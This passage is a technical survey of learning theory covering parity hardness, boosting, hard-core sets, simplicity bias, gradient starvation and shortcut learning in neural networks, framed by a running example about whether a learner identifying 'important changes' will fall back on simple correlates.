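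A learner can get very little information about a parity from averages, because any two different parities agree on exactly half of all inputs. If it has found two of three positions, it sees the same 50% agreement as if it had found none, so it can't tell that it is making progress. More sophisticated queries don't help much. The squared correlations between any one query and all 2ⁿ possible parities add up to at most 1, so at most 1/τ² parities can change the answer by more than the tolerance τ. With 50 bits and a tolerance of 1%, each query can test at most 10,000 of about 10¹⁵ parities, and covering them all takes more than 100 billion queries. If the learner knows that only k bits matter, the number of queries still grows as nᵏ, according to Barak and colleagues, although about k log n examples contain enough information to identify the parity.

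A learner that looks at individual examples can avoid this difficulty when the labels have no errors. Each example gives a linear equation modulo 2 whose unknowns record which positions count, and Gaussian elimination solves these equations in polynomial time. A few wrong labels ruin the method, because adding equations spreads the errors. For noisy parity over all n bits, the Blum–Kalai–Wasserman algorithm takes about 2^(O(n/log n)) steps, which *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes as far faster than brute force but still far from polynomial.

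### Which hardness results are still standing?

The statistical-query bound is an unconditional theorem, but the hardness of noisy parity is a conjecture. Researchers believe that finding k relevant bits takes n^(Ω(k)) steps, even when very few labels are wrong. Michael Alekhnovich first stated this conjecture explicitly in 2003, and several cryptographic schemes depend on it.

Many other hardness results in computer science assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which is false. The hypothesis was about 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of conditions, each of which requires at least one of three variables or their negations to be true. It held that every algorithm for 3-SAT with n variables needs at least 2^(cn) steps, for some constant c above zero. In October 2026, OpenAI published an algorithm that needs only about 2^(O(n log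 log n/√log n)) steps, as Lance Fortnow explained in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) on his blog, Computational Complexity. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) separately refuted the hypothesis.

This does not affect the noisy-parity conjecture, which concerns random inputs and does not rest on the hypothesis, since the hypothesis concerns the worst inputs. In *Towards Worst-case Hardness for Low-Noise LPN*, Aggarwal, Gupta and colleagues (2026) call it a central open question whether the hardness of noisy parity can be based on any worst-case assumptions. The new algorithm also offers no obvious shortcut for solving noisy parity. Its running time for n variables grows faster than that of the Blum–Kalai–Wasserman algorithm for n bits, and writing noisy parity as a 3-SAT problem would add many variables.

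Other results about learning have lost their support. Cavalar, de Rezende and colleagues, in *ETH-Hardness of Learning Monotone Circuits and Approximating Their Size*, showed that learning certain small monotone formulas takes n^(Ω(log n)) steps if the randomized version of the hypothesis holds. That version is about algorithms that may, but need not, make random choices, so Anthropic's algorithm, which makes none, disproves it too. The theorem is therefore no longer a reason to think these formulas are hard to learn. They may still be, since, as Computational Complexity notes, the failure of the hypothesis does not make its consequences false.

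### Concepts that can be learned in steps

Some targets contain a parity and are still much easier to learn, because their simpler parts give the learner somewhere to start. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2022), in *The merged-staircase property*, compared two functions of three bits hidden among d bits. They wrote each bit as +1 or −1, which turns the parity of several bits into their product:

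h₁ = z₁z₂z₃

h₂ = z₁ + z₁z₂ + z₁z₂z₃.

The target is a number, so the natural measure is squared error. The table gives the share of that error that remains after the best prediction from the bits already known.

| Bits known | Error left for h₁ | Error left for h₂ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| z₁ | 100% | 67% |
| z₁ and z₂ | 100% | 33% |
| All three | 0% | 0% |

Unlike h₁, h₂ has a simple correlate, the first bit, from which a network can start learning. Once the network has found that bit, it can then find the second through the product z₁z₂, and the third through z₁z₂z₃.

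Abbe and colleagues proved that this greatly affects how much data a network needs. They studied wide networks with two layers of weights, trained by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates each gradient from a small batch of examples. In their setting, such a network can learn h₂, but not h₁, from a number of examples proportional to d. Methods that only adjust the weights on a fixed list of features need on the order of d³ examples for either function.

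Their general condition is that the function's terms can be ordered so that each adds at most one new bit. The function z₁ + z₂ + z₃ + z₄ + z₁z₂z₃z₄ meets this condition because the first four terms introduce all the bits used in the last one. The function z₁ + z₁z₂ + z₃z₄ doesn't, because z₃ and z₄ first appear in the same term. The condition is necessary in their setting and nearly sufficient, with some symmetric functions as exceptions.

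So a simple correlate can be a step toward learning the hard concept as well as a fallback. If "important change" resembles h₂, a learner that starts with the size of a change may go on to learn which kinds of big change matter. If the concept instead resembles a correlate plus a separate parity, the learner may learn only the correlate.

### What networks do on parity

Networks can learn small cases of parity, even though the statistical-query bound suggests the problem is intractable. Barak and colleagues trained 15 network configurations on fresh random strings of n = 10, 20 or 30 bits, of which k = 2, 3 or 4 were relevant. For every combination of settings, there was at least one step size at which at least a fifth of the 25 trials reached 100% accuracy within 100,000 steps. On these small problems, the number of steps grew roughly as n raised to a power proportional to k, which is close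 to the statistical-query limit. It grew faster than that on larger problems.

Most of the networks performed at chance for a long time and then improved abruptly. During the plateau, a network does as well as the base-rate guess, so it meets Christiano's standard, and you can't tell from its loss that it is about to learn the concept.

Barak and colleagues found several reasons to reject the idea that the networks were searching at random until they got lucky. A random search would sometimes succeed almost at once, but none of the million runs they examined did. How long a network took depended mostly on its starting weights and hardly at all on which examples it saw. Making networks wider also brought diminishing returns, whereas a random search would gain from having more places to look.

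Instead, training slowly amplifies a very faint signal. This can be seen in a single ReLU unit, which adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the total if it is positive and zero otherwise. If the unit starts with a weight of 1 on every bit, again written as +1 or −1, the first gradient for each weight is, up to sign, half the correlation between a majority vote of all the bits and the label multiplied by that weight's bit. This product is a parity of k − 1 bits if the bit is one of the k relevant ones, because the bit cancels out of the label, and a parity of k + 1 bits if it is irrelevant. A majority vote correlates more strongly with the smaller parity. With 31 bits and k = 4, the two correlations are about 0.005 and 0.0006, so the relevant weights move a little more. Seeing the larger correlation clearly takes on the order of 1/0.005², or 40,000, examples. Barak and colleagues could follow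 this progress in the weights while the loss stayed flat.

In other runs, the network trained repeatedly on a limited set of examples. It first memorized the labels, reaching zero error on the training examples while staying at chance on new ones. Much later, its error on new examples suddenly fell, a pattern called grokking.

These experiments also show that the statistical-query bound doesn't fully predict what happens in real training. *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks* (2025) points out that the bound assumes the worst possible errors in the averages, while the errors in SGD are random. A sufficiently contrived network can carry out Gaussian elimination as SGD trains it, and so learn any parity. The bound also applies only to learning an unknown parity, so it doesn't explain why a single fixed parity, such as the parity of all n bits, should be hard. In practice,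 the parity of all n bits is no easier to learn than the others. The 2025 paper gives a hardness result for a fixed parity in networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units. It explains that any such result has to depend on the network and the training method, because some learner could have the answer built in.

### What boosting implies about hard concepts

Parity is an extreme case, and "important change" does have a simple correlate. But for any concept that stays hard, the simple rules stop working on some mixture of cases. This follows from a result about combining weak rules.

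Robert Schapire proved in 1990 that a learner that can always do slightly better than chance can be turned into one that is highly accurate. "Always" is a strong condition here. It means that however anyone weights the inputs, some simple rule is right at least 50% + g of the time under that weighting. The best-known method of combining such rules is AdaBoost, which Schapire later developed with Yoav Freund:

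1. Give all the training examples equal weight and find a simple rule that beats chance.
2. Raise the weights of the examples that the rule got wrong, until the rule is right exactly half the time under the new weights. If it was right 60% of the time, this means multiplying the weights of its mistakes by 1.5 relative to the others.
3. Find a simple rule that beats chance under the new weights, and repeat.
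4. After T rounds, let the rules vote, with more accurate rules counting for more.

After T rounds, the vote is wrong on at most a fraction exp(−2g²T) of the training examples. For g = 0.1, this bound falls to 1% after about 230 rounds.

The same result implies that if no vote of 231 simple rules gets 99% of the training examples right, then at some round AdaBoost must have produced weights under which no simple rule was right even 60% of the time. A large network can easily compute a vote of this size if small networks can compute the individual rules. So if a concept is too hard for large networks, some weighting of the examples leaves every simple rule close to chance.

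A weighting like this is easy to construct for size alone. Of a million changes in the running example, 1,000 are big and important, 99,000 are big and unimportant, 90 are small and important, and 899,910 are small and unimportant. If each group gets a quarter of the total weight, then by weight half of the big changes and half of the small ones are important, so size is useless for predicting importance. But each small important change then counts about 10,000 times as much as a small unimportant one. A weighting this lopsided may be very different from the mix of cases a system would actually meet.

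### Hard-core sets

Russell Impagliazzo's hard-core lemma of 1995 rules out such extreme weightings. If every circuit up to a certain size gets a concept wrong on at least a fraction δ of inputs, then there is a set of inputs on which no somewhat smaller circuit does much better than chance. Impagliazzo showed that this set, the hard core, can make up about a fraction δ of all inputs, and Thomas Holenstein later raised this to 2δ. A larger set is impossible in general, because a circuit that guesses at random on 2δ of the inputs and gets the rest right is wrong on exactly δ of them. To limit circuits of a given size to 50% + ε accuracy on the hard core, the lemma requires the concept to be hard for circuits larger by a factor of at least about 1/ε².

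Klivans and Servedio (2003), in *Boosting and Hard-Core Sets*, showed that Impagliazzo's construction can be seen as a boosting algorithm. Ordinary boosting isn't quite enough to prove the lemma, because it may put nearly all the weight on a few hard examples. Kale (2007), in *Boosting and hard-core set constructions*, gave a boosting method that never puts too much weight on any one example, as a hard-core set requires.

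A newer version of the lemma is closer to Christiano's argument. Casacuberta, Dwork and Vadhan (2023), in *Complexity-Theoretic Implications of Multicalibration*, started from the theorem that a simple multicalibrated predictor exists for any target. The inputs that receive the same prediction form a cell. For an allowed error of ε, there are on the order of 1/ε cells, and a fairly small circuit can compute which cell an input belongs to. Within each cell that is not too small, no simple rule can distinguish the true labels from flips of a coin with the cell's base rate, so that base rate is nearly the best simple prediction for every input in the cell.

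In that sense every concept, hard or not, has a simple correlate, namely the cell that an input falls in, but knowing the cell may not help predict the label. If the simple rules are those that read fewer than k bits, the parity of k uniformly random bits needs only one cell, with a base rate of 50%. An easy concept has cells with base rates near 0 or 1. Hardness limits how informative the cells can be. If every simple rule is wrong at least a fraction δ of the time, then so is the rule of guessing each cell's majority label, which means that the minority label's share of a cell, averaged over inputs, is at least δ.

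The theorem is about how easily a circuit can compute the cells, not how easily a learner can find them. For example, if the simple rules include all parities of three bits, two cells describe a three-bit parity perfectly, but a network still has to learn which three bits matter.

Casacuberta and colleagues also showed that each sufficiently large cell has its own hard core. If a fraction b of the cell has the rarer label, the hard core makes up at least 2b of the cell. Suppose the 100,000 big changes form one cell, so that no simple rule predicts importance among them better than the 1% base rate. Its hard core then contains at least 2,000 changes, roughly all 1,000 important ones and 1,000 randomly chosen unimportant ones. The accuracy of simple rules on the hard core can exceed 50% by up to ε/b, so a rarer label requires a smaller ε and more cells for the same guarantee. With b = 1%, keeping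 accuracy below 60% requires an ε of 0.001 and on the order of a thousand cells.

Half of these 2,000 changes are important, so a learner that kept giving each a 1% chance of being important would have an average log loss of 2.31, far worse than the 0.69 it could get by answering 50%. But no simple rule can pick out the 2,000. If one could, the best prediction for them would rise from 1% to 50%, and the base rate would no longer be the best simple guess. Selecting such a mixture therefore requires information that the simple rules lack. An investigator could do it after the fact by pairing each change that turned out to matter with a similar one that did not. The theorem doesn't imply that the cases a system meets in use will ever be mixed in this way.

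## Why does training favour the simple feature, and for how long?

A network starts with small random weights and changes them a little at a time, so it passes through cruder predictors before reaching its final one. If it learns the simple correlated feature well before the target concept, it may rely on the simple feature only because training stopped too soon. Whether more training would help depends on how learning one feature affects learning the other, and on how much data there is.

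### The order of learning

Networks often begin training by ignoring the input. Rubruck, Bauer and colleagues (2024), in *Early learning of the optimal constant solution in neural networks and humans*, trained networks on items that fell into nested categories. The networks first gave every item the same answer, the average of all the labels, and only later distinguished them. Rubruck and colleagues proved that deep linear networks, which have several layers of weights but no nonlinear steps, must begin this way if they have adjustable constants called bias terms and the data are suitably symmetric. People who practiced the task over three days also began this way, as did image-processing networks on pictures of digits. In the running example, this stage would be the constant guess of 0.109%.

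The mathematics of deep linear networks also shows which features come next. Suppose a network with two layers of weights starts with a tiny response a₀ to some feature. Let s measure how strongly the feature is correlated with the labels, d how much it varies in the inputs, and τ how slowly training proceeds. Under squared loss, the response follows an S-shaped curve toward its final value, s/d, and gets halfway there at time

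t = (τ/2s) ln(s/(d·a₀) − 1).

The logarithm changes slowly, so a feature with half the correlation takes roughly twice as long.

Nonlinear networks also learn something simple first. In *SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity*, Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019) measured how much of a network's early success a linear classifier could account for. They used I(F; Y) − I(F; Y | L), where F is the network's answer, L is the linear classifier's and Y is the label. This is the information that F gives about the label minus what it still gives once L is known. One task was to tell five kinds of small photographs from five others. When the network had become as accurate as the best linear classifiers, a linear classifier accounted for 80% of its success, whereas a random classifier of the same accuracy would have accounted for 31%. The 80% is somewhat high because, for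 this task, they searched for the linear classifier that best matched the network. As training continued, the network improved but kept the part of its success that the linear classifier accounted for, even after it had fitted every training label.

A nonlinear feature can also be simple to learn. In *SGD learning on neural networks*, Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023) conjectured that training time depends on the largest leap, meaning the largest number of new input bits that the network has to find at once. The network learns in steps, with a plateau before each. They proved a version of this for two-layer networks, with some technical changes to how SGD runs. A correlate that takes a small leap is therefore learned before a target that takes a large one, and much earlier when there are many input bits to search.

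### How learning one feature slows another

Under log loss, each example changes the weights less once the network classifies it correctly. The network therefore doesn't learn each feature independently of the others, so an early start matters more than it otherwise would.

To see this, write the label y as +1 or −1, and let the network's score f be the logarithm of the odds it gives to +1. The margin m = yf is positive when the network is right. The log loss is then ln(1 + e⁻ᵐ), and the size of its slope is

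1/(1 + eᵐ).

The strength of an example's pull on the network equals the probability that the network gives to the wrong label. In an untrained network, every example has a margin of 0 and a pull of 0.5. Once a shortcut alone provides a margin of 5, the pull of an example that agrees with the shortcut falls to about 0.007. An example that contradicts the shortcut has a margin of −5 and a pull of 0.993, about as much as 148 agreeing examples combined. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) named this effect gradient starvation and described how frequent features left little gradient for learning rarer ones.

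The severity of the starvation depends on how many exceptions the shortcut has. Suppose the core feature always matches the label and the shortcut matches it in a fraction λ of cases. While the network is learning the shortcut, examples where the shortcut matches the label push the shortcut's score up, and the exceptions push it down. These effects balance when the network gives probability λ to the label that the shortcut indicates, which is the base-rate guess. The shortcut's score is then ln(λ/(1 − λ)).

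Agreeing and contradicting examples push the core feature in the same direction. The agreeing ones contribute λ(1 − λ) and the contradicting ones (1 − λ)λ, for a total of 2λ(1 − λ). Without the shortcut, the total would be 0.5, so the core feature's pull is 4λ(1 − λ) times its normal strength. Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024) derived this factor in *Complexity Matters* for a network in which one part has settled at the base-rate guess and the rest still has almost no output.

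| Shortcut matches the label | Score at the base-rate guess | Pull left for the core feature |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 100% |
| 80% | 1.4 | 64% |
| 90% | 2.2 | 36% |
| 95% | 2.9 | 19% |
| 99% | 4.6 | 4% |
| 99.9% | 6.9 | 0.4% |

At 99%, one example in a hundred contradicts the shortcut, and these few examples supply half of the pull that remains.

Starvation barely affects the running example. If a fraction p of the changes in a group is important and the network guesses p for each of them, the average pull is 2p(1 − p). Learning the size of changes lowers the average over all changes from 0.00218 to 0.00216, a drop of less than 1%. A shortcut starves other features only if it predicts most labels much better than the constant guess did, and knowing that 1% of big changes are important doesn't improve predictions nearly enough. A network that learns only "big change" must be stuck for another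 reason, such as having seen very few important changes.

When the shortcut is strong, starvation can persist however long the network trains. In *Gradient Starvation*, Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020) trained a network with 500 hidden units to separate two crescents of points on a plane. When the crescents overlapped horizontally, the network used both coordinates and drew a curved boundary. When they were shifted slightly, so that a straight line could just separate them, the network used only the horizontal coordinate and drew the line very close to the points. Longer training, other optimizers, other architectures and the usual methods for preventing overfitting did not restore the curved boundary.

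They also proved a theorem about where training ends rather than how fast it gets there. It covers two coupled features in a network so wide that its output is nearly a linear function of its weights, trained with log loss and a small penalty on large weights. In this setting, strengthening the stronger feature lowers the network's final response to the weaker one, though not necessarily to zero.

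If overconfidence in the shortcut causes the problem, limiting confidence should help. Pezeshki and colleagues tested this by penalizing large scores, a method they call spectral decoupling. They used Colored MNIST, where the classifier has to tell handwritten digits 0–4 from 5–9. The digits' color matched the label in 80% to 90% of training cases but only 10% of test cases. Test accuracy was 23.7% with ordinary training and 68.4% with the penalty, not far below the 73.0% of a network given only gray digits.

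On blank images that showed only the color, both networks were right 9.4% of the time, so the penalty had not stopped the network from learning color. It had made the network less certain about color, which allowed shape to outweigh it. Two details of the experiment complicate this result. A quarter of the labels were deliberately wrong, which made color a better guide than shape in training. Pezeshki and colleagues also used the test conditions to choose the strength of the penalty, which is impossible in practice without knowing how the data will change.

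### Varying the difficulty of the shortcut

In most image datasets, nobody can say exactly how much simpler the shortcut is than the core feature. Qiu and colleagues therefore defined both as functions of bits. The core feature depends on one set of bits and always gives the label. The shortcut is a simpler function of a separate set and agrees with the label in a fraction λ of cases. The other bits are irrelevant. In some experiments both functions were parities, and in others both were staircases, which a network can learn one bit at a time. The networks had a single hidden layer of 100 units and trained on fresh examples throughout.

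For parities, the difference is there from the first step, in the faint signal that Barak and colleagues traced to a majority vote of all the bits. Suppose the shortcut is a parity of s bits and the core feature a parity of c bits, among n bits in all. If a unit starts with equal weights on every bit, the gradient on the bits of each feature exceeds the gradient on irrelevant bits by

shortcut: (λ − ½)(ξₛ₋₁ − ξₛ₊₁)

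core feature: ½(ξ_c₋₁ − ξ_c₊₁),

up to sign, where ξₖ is the correlation of that vote with a parity of k bits. With 31 bits, a two-bit shortcut that is right 90% of the time starts with an excess of 0.060, about 22 times the 0.0028 of a four-bit core feature. Its excess would be the larger of the two even if it were right only 52% of the time.

Qiu and colleagues then measured how long the networks took to learn the core feature. Simpler shortcuts generally delayed it more, but even a shortcut almost as complex as the core feature caused a noticeable delay. More reliable shortcuts also delayed it more. The effect of reliability was small until the shortcut was right about 80% of the time, and then grew sharply. Even when the shortcut was right 99% of the time, the networks eventually learned the core feature perfectly if they had unlimited examples. With a fixed training set, the networks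 in many of the parity runs had still learned the core feature poorly by the end.

Several methods for reducing a network's reliance on shortcuts depend on the network learning the shortcut first and the core feature later. One of them, Just Train Twice, trains a network briefly, collects the examples it gets wrong, and trains a second network that gives those examples extra weight. If the first network has learned only the shortcut, its errors should be exactly the examples where the shortcut points to the wrong label.

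That works for parities, where networks learn the shortcut suddenly and well before the core feature. With staircases, Qiu and colleagues found that networks learn the two together, so the errors never single out the exceptions. They measured the overlap between the examples that such methods selected and the true exceptions as the number in both groups divided by the number in either. It never reached 0.5 on a hard staircase dataset or on pairs of pictures where the core feature was cat versus dog and the shortcut truck versus car. Retraining on the selected examples did not help either. On the staircase data, all four methods they tried lowered the correlation with the core feature from 0.56 under ordinary training to between −0.31 and 0.28. They argue that this weakness doesn't show up on popular test datasets because their shortcuts are so much simpler than the core features.

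Yang, Dziugaite and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias*, measured simplicity by signal strength instead. In their model, each input is the sum of a core vector, a shortcut vector and random noise. They proved that a wide two-layer network's response to each feature grows linearly early in training. For the core feature of a class, the growth rate is proportional to the vector's squared length times the number of examples in the class. For the shortcut, it is proportional to the vector's squared length times the difference between the number of examples where the shortcut appears with that class and the number where it appears with the other.

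Waterbirds contains 1,113 waterbirds, and the water background appears with 873 more waterbirds than landbirds. If the pictures fitted this model, the network would respond more to the background than to the bird once the background's squared length reached 1.27 times the bird's.

Their second theorem describes a slightly later moment. Let R be the noise in a feature divided by the length of its vector. If the classes are balanced and exceptions make up a vanishing share of the data, then on typical examples the core feature contributes at most about

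√2 · R_shortcut / R_core

to the output, on a scale where the labels are ±1. With a shortcut ten times cleaner than the core feature, the limit is 0.14, so the shortcut determines nearly all of the output. This is true even when the core feature is the more reliable guide to the label. But the bound applies at one particular time and doesn't rule out a later recovery.

### A proof for the XOR problem

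The results so far either assume that part of the network has already learned the shortcut, or treat the network as almost linear. LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, followed an ordinary two-layer network from its random starting weights. The label is the XOR (parity) of the first two of d bits, and the third bit is the shortcut, which matches the label in a fraction λ of cases. The network trains on fresh batches with log loss.

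1. At first, some units have a weight on the third bit that works against their effect on the output. A very short phase corrects this, and every unit then pushes the answer toward the third bit.
2. The weights on the third bit grow exponentially. The weights for the XOR grow at a similar rate, but they start with a push that is smaller by a factor of about √d, so they fall far behind.
3. As the margin γ from the third bit increases, the growth of its weights slows down. The growth of the XOR weights falls by a factor of about e^(−γ), which nearly stops it.

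LaBonte and Muthukumar proved that a network trained for as many steps as it would need to learn the XOR without a shortcut is right on almost every case where the third bit matches the label and wrong on almost every case where it doesn't. The proof requires small starting weights, large batches and very few mismatches, whose share must fall faster than 1/log d as the number of bits, d, grows.

That last condition affects how long the preference lasts. In the third phase, the shortcut's growth is proportional to λ − σ(γ), where σ(γ) = 1/(1 + e^(−γ)) is the probability the network assigns to the label indicated by the third bit. Growth stops when σ(γ) = λ, which is the base-rate guess. If there are very few exceptions, the run ends before the network reaches that point. If exceptions make up a fixed share of the data, the network reaches it, and the XOR may then catch up with the shortcut.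 In simulations with 100 bits and enough exceptions, several units began to learn the XOR after about 500 steps.

LaBonte and Muthukumar also calculated the catch-up time for a single idealized unit. If the XOR weight starts at w₀ and γ* = ln(λ/(1 − λ)), it overtakes the shortcut's weight at about

t = ln(√γ*/w₀) / (2λ(1 − λ)γ*),

measured in units of one over the learning rate. For w₀ = 0.01, this is about 13 if the shortcut is right 90% of the time, 59 at 99% and 404 at 99.9%. Having a tenth as many exceptions thus makes the delay five to seven times as long. They leave open a proof for a whole network.

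Batch size may matter too. Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, also found that networks trained on Colored MNIST learned color quickly and that the digit became dominant only later. Smaller batches, which make each step more random, reduced the reliance on color, while random noise in the images increased it. They predict that gradient descent on the full dataset mainly trains the part of the network that handles the shortcut, while small batches mainly train the part that handles the core feature, but they assume that both parts already exist. Their prediction also seems to conflict with the XOR simulations, where the core feature emerged even with batches of 5,000, so it is too early to call small batches a general remedy.

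### How much data a feature needs

In the experiments with fresh examples, more training always meant more data. With a fixed dataset, a network can train on the same examples any number of times without learning the core feature, so the effect of the amount of data needs a separate explanation.

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as a way of sending a message. Suppose a sender has to transmit N labels to someone who already has the inputs. The sender can first describe a predictor p, which takes L(p) bits, and then send whatever the predictor leaves uncertain, which takes its log loss in bits for each label. Some of that loss is unavoidable because the labels are partly random. Marty and colleagues propose that a network behaves as if it chose the predictor that minimizes

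L(p) + N × (excess loss of p per case).

Describing a feature takes a fixed number of bits, while the excess loss from using a simpler feature grows with the number of cases, N. If a more complex feature takes ΔL extra bits to describe and saves Δ bits per case, its total savings exceed the extra description length once N is greater than ΔL/Δ.

In the running example, knowing whether a change is big saves 0.0020 nats, or 0.0029 bits, per case. If describing "big change" takes 20 bits, enough to pick one feature out of a million, the savings exceed the length of the description after about 6,900 cases, of which only seven or eight are important changes. With fewer cases, a learner of this kind does better to give every change the same probability, even though it could learn to tell big changes from small ones. Christiano's claim that a learner will do as well as the base-rate guess therefore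 holds only above a minimum amount of data, even for a very simple correlate.

A learner that recognized importance perfectly would save the remaining 0.0094 bits per case. The table shows how many cases would be needed to justify perfect recognition for two invented description lengths.

| Feature | Extra description | Saving per case | Cases needed | Important cases among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
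| "Big change" | 20 bits | 0.0029 bits | 6,900 | 7 or 8 |
| "Important change", short | 1,000 bits | 0.0094 bits | 106,000 | 116 |
| "Important change", long | 1,000,000 bits | 0.0094 bits | 106 million | 116,000 |

Each example of an important change justifies about 8.6 bits of description. If Yudkowsky was right that a description of "important" would fill a library, and the library holds a billion bits, a learner starting from nothing would need more than 100 million such examples to justify the full description. Until then, it would keep using the size of the change or a partial description of what matters.

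These figures depend on how one measures description length. With the shortest description, a parity of three bits among 30 takes only 12 bits to specify and saves one bit per example. The savings should therefore offset those 12 bits after 12 examples, far fewer than real networks need.

Marty and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring how quickly a given network learns each feature. They train it on larger and larger datasets in which only that feature is informative, and add up its extra loss on new cases until it has finished learning. A feature that takes the network many examples to learn counts as complex, even if its definition is short. The theory could still fail to fit, because they measure each feature alone and then predict what the network will do when several are present.

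Marty and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits, again with the task of telling 0–4 from 5–9. In the first experiment, the digit's shape always indicated the right label, and its color did so 75% of the time. Small networks with two hidden layers relied on color when they had few training images and on shape when they had many. Using color alone leaves 0.81 bits of uncertainty per image, so if shape took 1,000 more bits to describe than color, the switch to shape should come after about 1,200 images. When the researchers made color less reliable, the switch came earlier, as the theory predicts.

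In the second experiment, more data made the network less robust. The researchers labeled each image by its digit and then flipped 15% of the labels, so a network using only shape could be right at most 85% of the time. The images came from two environments in which each color indicated opposite labels. Each image also had a pattern of pixels along its right edge, drawn from a set of 50 used only in its environment. A network that memorized all 100 patterns could use them to identify the environment, and then use color to predict even the flipped labels. The networks relied on shape when trained on a moderate amount of data but switched to the patterns when trained on more, which would not help in a new environment with different patterns.

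Something similar could happen with "important change". Suppose two teams of reviewers label the changes by different standards, and small details of the records reveal which team labelled them. With enough data, a learner would do better in training by memorizing those details than by relying only on what both teams consider important. Its predictions would then go wrong when a third team took over. In such cases, there can be a middle range of dataset sizes where the learner has enough data to benefit from the robust feature but too little to benefit from the complex, unreliable one. If the unreliable feature is simple enough, no such range exists.

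Across all their settings, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976. The theory predicts a sudden switch because it considers only predictors that use one kind of feature at a time, but the networks switched gradually. Marty and colleagues used only small networks and simple images because measuring the description lengths takes a lot of computation. They don't know how well the theory works when many partly reliable features overlap.

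### Is the preference a delay or permanent?

In both the gradient and compression accounts, how long the preference lasts depends on the cases where the shortcut fails. In the gradient account, once a network has learned the shortcut, the remaining gradient toward the core feature is proportional to λ(1 − λ), where λ is the probability that the shortcut predicts the label correctly. In the compression account, the core feature can then save at most the entropy of a label predicted with that probability, which is 0.47 bits per case when λ is 90% and 0.08 bits when it is 99%. Both quantities fall to zero when the shortcut matches every label.

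In that case the preference can be permanent. Pezeshki and colleagues give the example of a network that learns from a chess book in which a red arrow marks the best move in every position. The arrows explain all the answers, so once the network has learned to follow them, the book gives it no reason to learn chess. More copies of the same kind of book would not help. (If the network could learn both features about equally well, which one it uses depends on other things, and the next section deals with such contests.)

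With unlimited fresh data and a steady supply of exceptions to the shortcut, the preference for the simple feature delays learning of the core feature but doesn't prevent it. The clearest evidence comes from Qiu and colleagues, whose networks learned the core feature even when the shortcut was right 99% of the time. The XOR theorem doesn't contradict this, because it covers only a limited training time and a share of exceptions that shrinks toward zero.

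On a fixed dataset where the simple feature sometimes fails, a network may learn either that feature or the target concept. In Waterbirds, the background leaves 0.17 nats of uncertainty per image, or about 1,170 bits over the 4,795 training images. By the compression account, a network should learn to recognize the birds only if doing so takes fewer than 1,170 bits more to describe than recognizing the background. This is very little for a task as complicated as telling apart many species in different poses. Qiu and colleagues note that networks starting from random weights fail to learn the birds at all on this dataset, while networks already trained on a large collection of other photographs do much better. Marty and colleagues suggest this is because earlier training already provides much of the description, so the network has to learn only the rest from the new task.

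Even a network that learns the core feature usually keeps the shortcut. Qiu and colleagues found that shortcuts faded when they were right about 60% of the time, but stayed when they were much more reliable. Log loss gives a reason to keep them. Suppose the core feature contributes a score of γ_c toward the right label and the shortcut adds γₛ when it agrees and subtracts γₛ when it doesn't. The expected loss is

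λ ln(1 + e^(−γ_c − γₛ)) + (1 − λ) ln(1 + e^(−γ_c + γₛ)).

As γ_c, the network's confidence in the core feature, grows, the best value of γₛ falls, but only from ln(λ/(1 − λ)) to half of that. With a shortcut that is right 90% of the time, it falls from 2.2 to 1.1. If γ_c is 5, the network then gives the wrong label a probability of about 0.2% when the shortcut agrees with the core feature and 2% when it doesn't. Its answer is correct in both cases, but its confidence still depends on the shortcut.

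## Which of several correlated features does a network choose?

Christiano's learner can fall back on only one feature, the size of a change. A real record of a change would have many features that correlate with importance, such as the change's cost, the length of its description, and whether anyone marked it urgent. The premises don't determine which of these a learner will use. A learner that used description length might predict just as well in training but flag quite different changes once deployed.

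To find out which feature a network uses, researchers train it on data in which two features agree, so that either one gives the right label, and then test it on cases where they disagree. In Waterbirds, the two features are the bird and the background. In some experiments the features agree in every training case. In others they agree in only most cases, so researchers can test whether the network will use an easy feature that is less reliable than a hard one.

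### Networks that ignore a perfect feature

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, built data from coordinates of different complexity. On a linear coordinate, positive cases lie above zero and negative cases below it, so a single cut separates them. On a striped coordinate, the two classes alternate. Shah and colleagues measured simplicity by the number of straight pieces a classifier needs, which is four for a coordinate with five stripes. Each case had 50 coordinates, one linear and 49 with five stripes, and any of them could predict the label perfectly on its own.

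One way to test whether a network uses a coordinate is to shuffle that coordinate's values among the test cases, which breaks its link with the label. Shuffling the linear coordinate reduced the networks' accuracy to chance. Shuffling all 49 striped coordinates at once changed neither their accuracy nor their confidence. The result was the same with 249 striped coordinates and a network of 2,000 hidden units. When one coordinate had five stripes and all the others had seven, the networks used only the one with five.

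Shah and colleagues found the same pattern with images. They stacked a handwritten digit on top of a photograph, always pairing a zero with a car and a one with a truck. Four standard image networks used only the digit, although one of them could tell cars from trucks with 95.4% accuracy when it had only the photographs.

Another of their experiments is a bigger problem for Christiano's argument. They made the linear coordinate uninformative in 10% of cases, so that using it alone could give at most 95% accuracy. Each of the other coordinates, now with seven stripes, still predicted the label perfectly. Networks of six sizes all used only the linear coordinate and classified about 95% of new cases correctly. When trained on the same number of cases without the linear coordinate, they reached 100%. Adding an easy feature therefore made them less accurate, and an extensive search over training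 settings did not help.

These networks could learn the stripes but did worse than the stripes allowed, contrary to Christiano's third premise. The bound for learners that minimize training loss still holds, because it allows for statistical error. The networks got between 98% and 99.9% of the training cases right, so they must have fitted most of the cases that the linear coordinate could not classify, presumably by memorizing them. This left little training error to push them toward the stripes. Christiano's narrower claim about "big change" still holds for accuracy, since the networks did about as well as the simple feature allowed.

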